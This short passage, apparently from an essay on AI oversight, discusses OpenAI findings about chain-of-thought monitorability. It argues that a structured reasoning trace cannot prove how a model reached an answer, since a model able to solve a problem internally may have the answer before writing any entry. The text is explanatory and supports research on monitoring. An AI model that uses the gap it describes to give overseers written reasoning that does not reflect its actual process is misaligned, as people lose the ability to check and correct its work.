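These findings concern what models can do, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still work it out in writing when it has the chance. OpenAI also calls its two measures imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model. Still, the findings limit what a structured trace can be expected to prove. A form with 20 required fields makes a model write 20 entries, but a model that can solve the whole problem internally can have the answer before it writes the first one.
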